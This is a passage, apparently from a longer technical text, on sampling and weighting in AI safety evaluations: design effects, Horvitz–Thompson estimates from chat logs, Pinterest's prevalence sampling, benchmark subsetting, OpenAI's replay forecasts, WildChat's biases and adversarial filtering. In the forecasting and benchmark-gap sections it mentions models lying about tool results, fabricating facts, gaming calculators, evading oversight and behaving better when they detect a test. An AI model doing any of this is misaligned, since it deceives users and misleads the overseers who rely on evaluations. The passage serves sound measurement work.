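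Rules for excluding items can matter as much as the list of what to include. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues removed or changed tasks that many people would want done for good reasons. Their example is writing encryption functions, which are used in security software as well as ransomware. This was reasonable because developers are unlikely to make a model refuse such requests, and counting compliance as a failure would be unfair. But the rule excludes many of the requests that are hardest to judge. A model could score perfectly on HarmBench by refusing everything that looks dangerous and still handle ambiguous requests badly. *OpenSafeIntent* includes ambiguous prompts, along with clearly benign prompts on the same topics.

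Most evaluators combine several of these methods. An AIR-Bench prompt in dialect, for instance, had to come from a category on the list, appear in a model's draft, remain after human editing and then be rewritten by GPT-4o. Each step can exclude items that the others would have included.

### Copies and families

Overcoverage can distort a score, as undercoverage can. Suppose an evaluator merges several collections into a pool of 1,000 prompts. The model fails on 45 of 900 distinct prompts, or 5%. The other 100 are near-copies of a single jailbreak that always works. The pool's failure rate is 14.5%, but it would be about 5.1% if the evaluator had kept only one copy of the jailbreak.

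A household with two phone numbers is twice as likely to get a pollster's call, so the pollster can give it half the weight. An evaluator can likewise give each of 100 copies of an item a hundredth of the weight, or delete 99 of them. *Chain of Risk* deleted near-duplicates because repeated prompts could have given some sources or styles of jailbreak too much influence.

Some repeated prompts are useful data rather than errors. *Chain of Risk* drew some of its prompts from WildChat, which collects them from real users. If 50 people independently made the same request, the repeats are evidence of how common it is, and deleting them removes that evidence. In a pool of prompts written for a dataset, repeats usually reflect only how the writers worked.

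Prompts that aren't copies can still belong to a *family*, such as items from one template or paraphrases of one request. A model that fails on one member of a family is more likely to fail on the others, so each additional member adds less information than an unrelated prompt would. Survey statisticians know this from interviewing people in clusters. Ten neighbors tend to have more similar opinions than ten people from all over the country. They measure the loss with the *design effect*:

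design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. If *ρ* is 0, members of a family are no more alike than other prompts. If it is 1, they all succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated items that would carry the same information.

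Kaur works this out for *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide as much information as about 274 independent ones. At a failure rate of 8%, the margin of error grows from ±2.3 to ±3.2 percentage points. Kaur chose these values for illustration and didn't measure them on a benchmark, but the family size is realistic. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, but Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors after grouping requests for the same thing, using both automatic methods and their own judgment. That is about nine prompts per behavior. If a model treated every version of a behavior alike, the 520 prompts would provide no more information than 58.

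The formula also implies that as the number of items per template grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit, which is the number of templates divided by *ρ*. BBQ has 325 templates, so with a *ρ* of 0.1 it could never be equivalent to more than 3,250 unrelated questions. Its 58,492 items are already equivalent to about 3,100. Filling the templates with ten times as many labels would add almost nothing, while another hundred templates would raise the limit by 1,000. The true *ρ* could be higher or lower than 0.1, and it will differ between models.

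None of this matters for a claim about only the items in the dataset, and families can help when the evaluator wants to compare their members. Parrish and colleagues swap the people in a scene and keep everything else the same, so the difficulty of the scene cancels out and the effect of the group label is easier to see. *OpenSafeIntent* first deleted prompts that shared too much wording with others, then added four paraphrases of each ambiguous request to test whether rewording changed the model's behavior, which couldn't be tested with unrelated prompts. But anyone who uses such a dataset to estimate an overall failure rate should count the families as well as the prompts.

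### How evaluators choose their items

The most detailed evidence on how researchers select items comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language model benchmarks, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189 papers, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read and coded the 445 that remained. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concern alignment, so the results describe language model benchmarks in general.

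Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks used only *convenience sampling*, which means taking whatever data is easy to get. Another 27.0% used it for some of their items. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. Targeted sampling, in which researchers map out the task and pick items to cover it, was used at least in part by 55.2%. It can be a good way to include every topic, but it doesn't give the items known inclusion probabilities.

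When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The difference between 12% and 17% therefore means little, but random sampling would still be uncommon even if the coders had missed quite a few cases. The 17.1% probably overstates how many benchmarks support a claim about use, because a random sample from a convenient pool has the same gaps as the pool.

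Bean and colleagues give an example of how convenience affects content. Many benchmark builders reuse AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers.

Wang's survey has newer data on where items come from. The share of benchmarks with some model-generated material rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024, then leveled off at 53.1% in the first eight months of 2025 and 51.3% in the same months of 2026. For those months, the share with material from people or the real world fell from 86.3% in 2024 to 79.0% in 2026, while the share with material from programs or simulations rose from 25.0% to 32.7%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many benchmarks mix sources. Wang didn't measure how accurately the language model classified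 the sources, so the changes of a few points since 2024 could be errors. Errors are less likely to explain the much larger rise before that. If about half of new benchmarks now depend partly on generated items, a large part of the field could be missing requests that models tend not to generate.

Gaps can also persist across very large collections. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used language models to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including BBQ and MMLU, to the risks in the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own. A developer can therefore report good results on all six benchmarks without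 having any evidence about these abilities. Most of the six are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so other tests may cover them.

Safety benchmarks mostly miss risks that their builders did not anticipate. Yu and colleagues coded 210 of these benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks that the builders defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger risks that are already understood. Five test for problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, such as failures on unfamiliar kinds of data, and only two look for behavior that nobody had foreseen.

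A test of known risks is still useful, especially for checking that a new model hasn't become worse on an old problem. But its users need to know which risks it leaves out, and Yu and colleagues found this information for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%). For the rest, users have to work out the missing risks themselves before they can estimate the bias.

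## Drawing items from conversation logs with known probabilities

A company that runs a chatbot can use its log of user conversations as a sampling frame and draw items at random, instead of imagining what people might ask. Every item then has a known inclusion probability, so the company can estimate the failure rate in use and calculate a margin of error.

The evaluator first decides what counts as one entry in the log. For OpenAI's forecasts, Williams and colleagues sample single user messages, or turns, and have the new model answer each one in its original context. A conversation with 40 user messages therefore has 40 chances of selection. In *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), about 59% of conversations consist of a single exchange, but these contain only about 23% of the turns. A problem that arises mainly in long conversations will look more common in a sample of turns than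 in a sample that takes one turn from each conversation.

Next, the evaluator lists the ineligible entries. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports on 100,000 WildChat conversations drawn at random. Before the draw, the researchers removed every conversation that wasn't in English, that the chatbot refused immediately, or that WildChat's labels marked as explicit, adversarial or too unclear to classify. These exclusions suit a study of how ordinary conversations go wrong, but the results don't apply to attempts at misuse, which had no chance of selection.

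The evaluator then draws the turns and records each selected turn's inclusion probability. It is best to record the probabilities immediately, because the company may later retrain the classifier that set them, or users may delete their conversations.

Random drawing replaces the less reliable practice of grading conversations because someone complained, a system flagged them or a reviewer happened to notice them. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that conversations often reach human graders in these ways. Nobody knows the inclusion probabilities in such a sample, so any correction has to rely on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the sample.

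### Weighting what the sample finds

The standard way to estimate a rate from a probability sample is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which the statisticians D. G. Horvitz and D. J. Thompson published in 1952. The evaluator divides each sampled turn's outcome by its inclusion probability, adds up the results and divides the sum by the number of turns in the frame:

estimated rate = (1/*N*) Σ *y*/*π*.

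*N* is the number of eligible turns, and the sum runs over the sampled turns. For each one, *y* is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't, and *π* is its inclusion probability. Dividing by *π* is the same as multiplying by the design weight.

The estimator is unbiased: its average over all the samples the procedure could produce equals the true rate in the frame. A turn on which the model fails adds 1/*π* to the sum if the evaluator draws it, which happens with probability *π*, and 0 otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore *π* × 1/*π* = 1, the same as its contribution to the true number of failures. This holds however accurate the classifier used to set the probabilities is, except for turns with an inclusion probability of zero, which are never drawn and so never add anything.

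Suppose a log contains 800,000 eligible turns and a classifier flags 8,000 of them as risky. The evaluator draws one random sample from the flagged turns and another from the unflagged turns, which is called *stratified sampling*.

| | Turns in log | Turns drawn | Design weight | Failures found | Failures represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Unflagged | 792,000 | 8,000 | 99 | 4 | 396 |
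| Total | 800,000 | 10,000 | | 304 | 1,596 |

The weighted failure rate is 1,596 in 800,000, or 0.20%. The unweighted rate is 304 in 10,000, or 3.04%, which is about 15 times too high because flagged turns make up 20% of the sample but only 1% of the log.

Most of the uncertainty in the weighted rate comes from the four unflagged failures. A fifth unflagged failure would have raised the estimated number of failures by 99, while another flagged failure would have raised it by 4. The standard error is about 197 failures for the unflagged part and 55 for the flagged part. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the unflagged part accounts for about 93% of the total variance.

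The usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.05 percentage points, but it is unreliable with so few failures. Under a Poisson model, the standard choice for counts of rare events, a count of four is compatible with a true average of about 1.1 to 10.2. That puts the overall rate between roughly 0.16% and 0.28%, even if the flagged turns added no uncertainty.

Reviewing 6,000 more unflagged turns would reduce the margin of error from 0.050 to about 0.039 points. Using that time to finish the flagged turns would reduce it only to 0.048, even though the failures are concentrated there. The classifier is still very useful. A simple random sample of 10,000 turns would have given a margin of about 0.09 points, and the evaluator would have needed about 30,000 turns to match the stratified sample.

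Now suppose that the company had another 200,000 turns that it left out of the log because of users' privacy settings, and that the model failed on 1,000 of them (0.5%). The true rate is then 2,596 failures in a million turns, or 0.26%. The estimate of 0.20% is 0.06 percentage points too low, as the formula for coverage bias predicts. Reviewing every flagged turn and 80,000 unflagged ones would reduce the margin of error to about 0.015 points, but the estimate would still center on 0.20%, and even reviewing all 800,000 logged turns wouldn't close the gap.

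If an automatic grader can score the whole log, the evaluator can use the sample to correct the grader's estimate instead of estimating the rate from the sample alone. Statisticians in machine learning call this *prediction-powered inference*. For example, an automatic grader might find failures in 0.30% of the 800,000 turns. If human labels on a probability sample show that this is 0.08 percentage points too high, the corrected rate is 0.22%. Kawano and colleagues explain that the correction is itself a Horvitz–Thompson estimate, so a poor grader makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

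They also estimate a separate rate for each of many topics, some of which have only a few labels. Their model pulls the least precise estimates toward the values that other topics suggest. On a benchmark and a set of agent conversations for which they knew every outcome, this was more accurate than estimating each topic's rate separately.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses unequal inclusion probabilities every day to estimate what share of views went to posts that break a policy. In this estimate, a violating post with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for more than a year.

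The frame is every post that got at least one view that day. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to

views^*ν* × (risk score^*γ* + *ε*).

The risk score comes from Pinterest's safety models. The powers *ν* (nu) and *γ* (gamma) control how much views and risk affect a post's chance of being drawn, and *ε* (epsilon) is a small constant that keeps that chance above zero. If both powers are 1 and *ε* is negligible, a post with a risk score of 0.5 is 50 times as likely to be drawn as an equally popular post with a score of 0.01. New posts may not have a score yet, so the system can give them the day's median score to keep them in the frame.

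A language model then labels each sampled post as breaking the policy or not. To estimate the number of violating views, the system divides each violating post's views by its selection probability and adds up the results. It estimates total views in the same way from all the sampled posts, then divides the violating views by the total.

In three policy areas, using risk scores found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating posts per label as sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's rate from one week to the next. The rates are confidential, so outsiders can't check them, but Dobi and colleagues found negligible bias in a test on simulated data.

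The risk scores affect the precision of the estimate but not what it measures. When Pinterest updates a scoring model, its staff sample with both the old and new scores and check that the two estimates agree within their margins of error. A count of posts that the safety models caught would change whenever someone adjusted the models. User reports are not a good substitute either, since they correlated only weakly with the estimated rates.

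Pinterest's system has the same weakness as the example with four unflagged failures. With both powers set to 1, a violating post with a risk score of 0.01 counts 50 times as much in the estimate as one with a score of 0.5. If violations are rare, a few heavily weighted posts can shift a whole day's estimate. Pinterest's dashboards therefore show an effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

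That figure can also be too low. For the 10,000 turns in the earlier example, it would be about 8,200, although they gave an estimate of the failure rate as precise as one from about 30,000 randomly chosen turns. The formula depends only on how uneven the weights are, so it leaves out the benefit of sampling more heavily where failures are common.

Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, the daily figures vary more because of inconsistent labeling and changes in what people post than because of sampling, so more labels don't always help. The system also can't yet estimate how many users saw at least one violating post. To estimate that, Pinterest could sample users first and then views from each user.

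### Letting models choose the items

Pinterest uses models to guide the draw but knows every item's inclusion probability. Researchers who shrink large benchmarks to save money often use earlier models' results on each question to choose a small set that seems to predict the full score. The other questions have no chance of selection, so the evaluator can't use weights to estimate the full score.

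Random subsets are a strong alternative. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 70 benchmarks by the gap between a model's scores on the subset and the full benchmark. With a tenth of the items, the average errors in percentage points were as follows.

| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal benchmarks | 10 agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 6.78 | 6.66 | 7.84 |
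| TinyBenchmarks | 3.26 | 2.88 | 5.96 |
| ZipBench | 3.03 | 3.28 | 5.53 |
| Random | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| BestRand | 2.67 | 2.61 | 4.82 |

The first three methods use models' results to build the subset. None of them clearly beats random selection, and Anchor Points does much worse.

However, a random subset occasionally gives very inaccurate scores. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so if a draw contains too many easy ones, nearly every model's score will be too high, and testing more models doesn't average this error away. Ling and colleagues' BestRand method draws many random subsets, runs a few cheap models on a larger random pool, and keeps the subset on which their scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This makes large errors less common, but the questions no longer have exactly equal inclusion probabilities. An evaluator could estimate those probabilities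 by repeating the search many times.

Model-chosen subsets have an advantage over random ones when they are tiny and the goal is to rank models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, Anchor Points needed a difference of about 4 points, and random selection needed a larger one. Many of the models that people want to compare are closer than that. Ranking them often takes about 250 questions, and at that size random selection does about as well as the other methods.

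There is another reason to prefer random selection for new models. Kawano and colleagues report that, in earlier research, no model-based method consistently beat the average of a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the models used to build the method. Developers test new models largely because they expect them to be better.

### Forecasting a release from old conversations

Pinterest's estimate covers a past day, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a rate for future conversations. OpenAI estimates this by replaying old conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues tested this method on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasting each model's rate from conversations with the previous model. They used roughly 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

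The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful or sensitive content, such as harassment or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine include making up facts, lying about the results of a tool and claiming to be working in the background. An AI grader used the same instructions to judge the replayed responses and the real ones produced after release.

Besides the exclusions already described, such as Temporary Chats and API traffic, the frame left out conversations from employees, from the coding tool Codex and from users who didn't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The check after release used the same restricted traffic. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well OpenAI could forecast the eligible traffic, but don't include any error from leaving out the rest.

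The method was best at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. OpenAI also had scores on its hard prompts for nine of the content categories, which gave 27 comparisons between one model and the next. The success rates mentioned earlier come from the 13 comparisons with a large change in the rate. The replayed conversations were right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the gap narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

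Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by that much. Over all 27 comparisons, replaying conversations predicted the right direction of change 20 times, and the hard prompts 16 times. The advantage of replaying is probably real, but it rests on few cases.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The forecasts from replayed conversations were better in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average by the preregistered scoring rule. Four categories show how much the results varied, in cases per 100,000 responses.

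| Category | Forecast from replay | Forecast of no change | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Replaying conversations correctly predicted that the new model would lie about its tools three times as often. But it also predicted a fall in calculator hacking, which tripled, and that forecast was too low by a factor of 21. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change in 8. In the other 9 categories, where rates barely changed, it was closer in only 3 and mostly added error.

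The largest errors came from imperfect replay, not from using old conversations. Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The resulting rates should have matched the actual ones except for chance, but they didn't, probably because the test software differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error across all the forecasts as 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15.

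OpenAI staff were testing their own method. They registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026 and revised them in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

Another advantage of logged conversations over written prompts is that models rarely recognize them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled about 5% of both real and replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from the traditional evaluations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore have less opportunity to do so in a replay.

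Agents carry out long tasks with tools, and their work is harder to replay because the files and websites they used may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the old code and records of earlier tool use, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. The test also excluded sessions for which OpenAI no longer had all the code.

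### WildChat as a frame

Outside researchers can't draw from OpenAI's logs, so many use WildChat. To collect it, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. Users didn't need an account but had to agree to the release of their conversations. The first large version contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

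A random draw from WildChat is a probability sample of WildChat, but WildChat's users are not typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free, anonymous access may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to write explicit or prohibited material. The data fit parts of this explanation. About 16% of the conversations came from Russia and 10% from China. One jailbreak for erotic writing appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 per user.

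Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with random samples from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They stratified one sample by the number of days each user was active, because most people used Copilot on only a few days and a simple random sample would have contained few frequent users. They drew about 250 users who were active on one day, 250 who were active on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days.

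Even the least active WildChat users differed greatly from their Copilot counterparts. Creative writing made up 21.6% of their conversations, compared with 3.5% on Copilot, and programming made up 14.5%, compared with 5.1%. Overall, WildChat most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. A later, larger version of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, also contains many automated requests that repeat the same template, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024. The Copilot data cover only its English-language interface in 2024, and people used it heavily to look up facts, so some of the difference reflects the product rather than an error in WildChat.

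These differences affect any calculation that treats WildChat's proportions as those of ordinary use, including the earlier estimate that weighted refusal rates by WildChat's shares of sexual, violent and other requests. If WildChat attracted a larger share of people who wanted explicit stories, that estimate gives sexual requests too much weight.

WildChat can still provide rough forecasts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. On average, the estimated rates differed from the actual rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when replaying recent OpenAI traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly indicated which of two models would do better, compared with about 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to check whether a rate had risen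 by half. Its accuracy for other companies' models is unknown.

Outsiders can also build a frame by asking users for their own records. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 people who requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them. This approach can reach people who never visited WildChat, including some who opted out of model training. But participants needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the sample excludes light users. People with embarrassing or sensitive histories may also be less willing to donate them.

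### People, uses and failures missing from the log

Users who opt out of data sharing may ask about different things from those who don't. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), four students opted out of sharing their chats for training, and three of them saw it as an easy way to protect their information. Five others left sharing on, including one who had already removed most of the sensitive details. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), some students had already been using Temporary Chats to protect their information. These studies are far too small to show how many people do this, but they give a reason to expect that the conversations missing from the logs contain more about health, money or relationships, and that some of the remaining ones leave out the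 details that would make an answer risky.

The gap also differs between companies. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, OpenAI trains on conversations from free and Plus accounts unless the user opts out, while Google trains on free users' conversations but not on paying users' prompts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) adds that Anthropic required users to opt in until September 2025, and that Google and Meta gave no clear way to opt out. If each company applies its training rules to evaluations too, their logs represent different kinds of users. A difference between two companies' published failure rates could then come from their privacy settings rather than their models.

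Logs also can't contain uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can control a user's computer, people will ask it for things they never asked its predecessor. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the method works across such a jump in abilities. Even without such a jump, misbehavior rates in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers sampled GPT-5.2 conversations from more than seven weeks and later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

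Finally, a log sample of practical size will miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it, and an evaluator would need about 30 million for a 95% chance.

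Unequal probabilities can reduce these numbers. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to cause a serious failure and then correcting for it, much as Pinterest does for harmful posts. This works only if a classifier can recognize those conversations. A failure among the unflagged ones is about as hard to find as before. If the failure depends on a tool the old model didn't have, no conversation in the log will trigger it.

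## Filtering the items after they are collected

Evaluators rarely score every item they collect or sample, because the pool usually contains duplicates, broken questions, requests that every current model handles well, and requests that a lawyer has advised against publishing. Once a filter removes an item, that item's inclusion probability is zero, however carefully evaluators sampled it. The common filters change the score in different ways.

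| Filter | Items it removes | Usual effect on failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what current models fail | Items those models pass | Raises them, most of all for the models used in the filter |
| Keep what separates models | Items that all models pass or all fail | Widens the gaps between models |
| Drop what judges disagree on | Borderline cases | Lowers them if models fail more often on such cases |
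| Remove duplicates | All but one of each group of near-copies | Depends on how models handle the copied items |
| Legal and safety review | Items too sensitive to send or publish | Unknown unless someone tests the removed items |
| Retire leaked or saturated items | Items that models have seen in training, or that all models now pass | Raises them |

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) distinguishes fixed rules from filters that use models' outputs. A rule against prompts of under five words removes the same prompts whichever models exist, so the score still describes a clear population, prompts of at least five words. If the filter uses models' answers, the surviving items also depend on which models the evaluator happened to run.

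### Keeping what one model fails

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions and wants only hard ones. Model A fails 400, so the evaluator keeps those and discards the 600 that A passed. Model B, which the evaluator did not use for filtering, fails 200 of the 400 kept questions and 120 of the 600 discarded ones.

| | Questions | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Removed | 600 | 0 | 120 |
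| Whole pool | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 320 (32%) |

On the kept questions, A fails 100% of the time and B fails 50%. B's lead has grown from 8 percentage points to 50, although neither model has changed.

Like a gap in the frame, the filter can hide which model is better. If B had failed more than a third of the removed questions, it would have been worse on the whole pool, but the result on the kept questions would still have been 100% against 50%.

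The repair takes little work if the evaluator makes it before discarding anything. The evaluator keeps the 400 questions A failed and a random tenth of the 600 it passed, and gives each of those 60 a design weight of 10. B should fail about 12 of the 60, which represent 120 failures. Adding B's 200 failures on the questions A failed gives 320 in 1,000, or 32%. A fails none of the 60, so its failure rate returns to 40%.

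B's estimate will vary with which questions are drawn. With 60 questions representing 600, its margin of error is about 5.8 percentage points, which is just small enough to tell the two models apart. Keeping 300 of the passed questions would reduce the margin to about 1.9 points, but the dataset would have 700 questions instead of 460.

The repair also works if the models answer the questions again. Because answers vary between runs, A will pass some of the 400 questions the second time and appear to improve even though it hasn't changed. The weights stay correct because they depend only on how the evaluator chose each question. But the repair recovers only the failure rate on the pool, so if specialists wrote the 1,000 questions, 32% is still not the failure rate in actual use.

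A filter can bias estimates even if it doesn't exclude every pass. Kawano and colleagues sampled responses from PRISM, a set of conversations whose users had rated each response, and made rejected responses about twice as likely to be selected as others. When they took a plain average without correcting for this, the estimates stayed biased however many responses they included.

### Questions chosen against GPT-3

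TruthfulQA, an early test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, has published scores that show the effect. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote questions that some people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tried the questions on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and removed those that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Using what they had learned, they then wrote another 380 questions without testing them on the model. The average truthfulness scores, out of 100, were as follows. (The filtered column is calculated from the other two.)

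| Model | 437 filtered | 380 unfiltered | All 817 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 14.4 | 28.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 21.7 | 25.8 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 23.8 | 28.7 | 26.1 |

The largest GPT-3 did worse than the smaller one on the filtered questions and 2.6 points better on the other 380. That lead could be chance, but the difference between the two models' scores shifted by about 10 points from one set to the other, which is hard to explain without the filter.

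The filter affects Lin and colleagues' best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful, but it didn't create the whole pattern. They had not filtered against GPT-J or its smaller relatives, and on the unfiltered questions GPT-J scored 28.7 while the smallest model in its family scored 38.4. The two smallest GPT-3 models also beat the two largest. But GPT-3's apparent decline from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters comes entirely from the filtered questions.

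The unfiltered questions can't correct the score the way a random tenth would. Lin and colleagues wrote them expecting models to fail, so they don't represent the questions that GPT-3 passed.

### Filtering with several models

Evaluators now often filter with a group of models. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that built a safety benchmark in four days. It started with about two million harmful texts from websites, older benchmarks and language models, and finished with 23,446 prompts. One agent tried the prompts on several models and removed the prompts that no model failed. To control the benchmark's size, it also favored prompts that two models had failed over prompts that only one had failed.

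Without this filter, the benchmark would have had 69,436 prompts, and the gap between the safest and least safe models would have been 12.68 percentage points instead of 33.37. Zhu and colleagues present the wider gap as evidence that the benchmark is good at telling models apart, but the smaller number of prompts could account for nearly all of the increase. If no model fails any of the removed prompts, the filter leaves each model's failures unchanged but cuts the number of prompts by two thirds, so every failure rate and every gap roughly triples. That alone would widen the gap from 12.68 points to about 37.6.

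The choice of filter models could also have affected the ranking. Zhu and colleagues describe them only as "a random set of LLMs". In their main results for 20 models, four of the five lowest safety rates belong to Zhipu AI's GLM models. These models may simply be less safe, but if one of them was used as a filter, the benchmark would contain extra prompts that GLM models tend to fail. Readers can't tell from the description whether a GLM model was used.

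Li shows why a model can't gain from its own vote in such a filter. If four models vote and the evaluator keeps a question only when fewer than two of them pass it, model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three passes. The question then stays if A fails it and is removed if A passes it, so A's vote can only keep questions that A got wrong. The result holds whenever the evaluator scores the same answers that decided the filter.

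Keeping a random share of the removed prompts would fix this kind of filter too. Zhu and colleagues' filter removed about 46,000 prompts. If they had kept a random 5% of those and given each a weight of 20, the benchmark would have been about a tenth larger, and users could have estimated every model's failure rate on all 69,436 prompts.

### Do the rankings change?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested adversarial filtering on four language datasets with 18 models. They used each model in turn as the "adversary" and trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples. They then removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right, repeated the process, and scored all 18 models on the remaining examples.

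Filtering made the tests much harder. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of adversary. When the adversary and the tested model shared the same pretrained model, the tested model fell several places in almost every case and never rose.

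Some of the reshuffling in the rankings was noise. Guessing gives 33% on MNLI, so when all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On the two datasets where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

Newer evidence suggests a smaller effect. Li studied the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, whose builders had dropped questions that too many models on a panel answered correctly. This filter changed model rankings more than removing questions at random or by difficulty did, but mainly among models that scored close to guessing and among descendants of Meta's Llama 2, whose line held half of the panel's votes. Li could not establish any ranking reversal among the panel models and the systems not derived from them. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, models that voted were also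 penalized when they answered in a different prompt format. Giving half of the panel's seats to one line of models also slightly hurt models from that line that had not voted.

These results suggest that a filtered dataset can usually rank unrelated models whose scores clearly differ. It is a poor basis for ranking models with close scores, or for comparing a model used to build it with one that wasn't. Most safety tests ask for free-form answers, so their scores don't bunch together near a guessing level, but the penalty for models used in the filtering doesn't depend on the format. Phang and colleagues recommend against using the adversary model to measure the filtered test's difficulty.

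Choosing items that separate the current leaders has a similar problem. Li cites a study of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, in which no two neighboring entries in the top 30 had a statistically significant difference in score. When the entries were rescored on only the tasks that some but not all of the top 20 had solved, the scores spread out and three neighboring pairs swapped places, but the differences between neighbors were still not significant.

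### What filtering is good for

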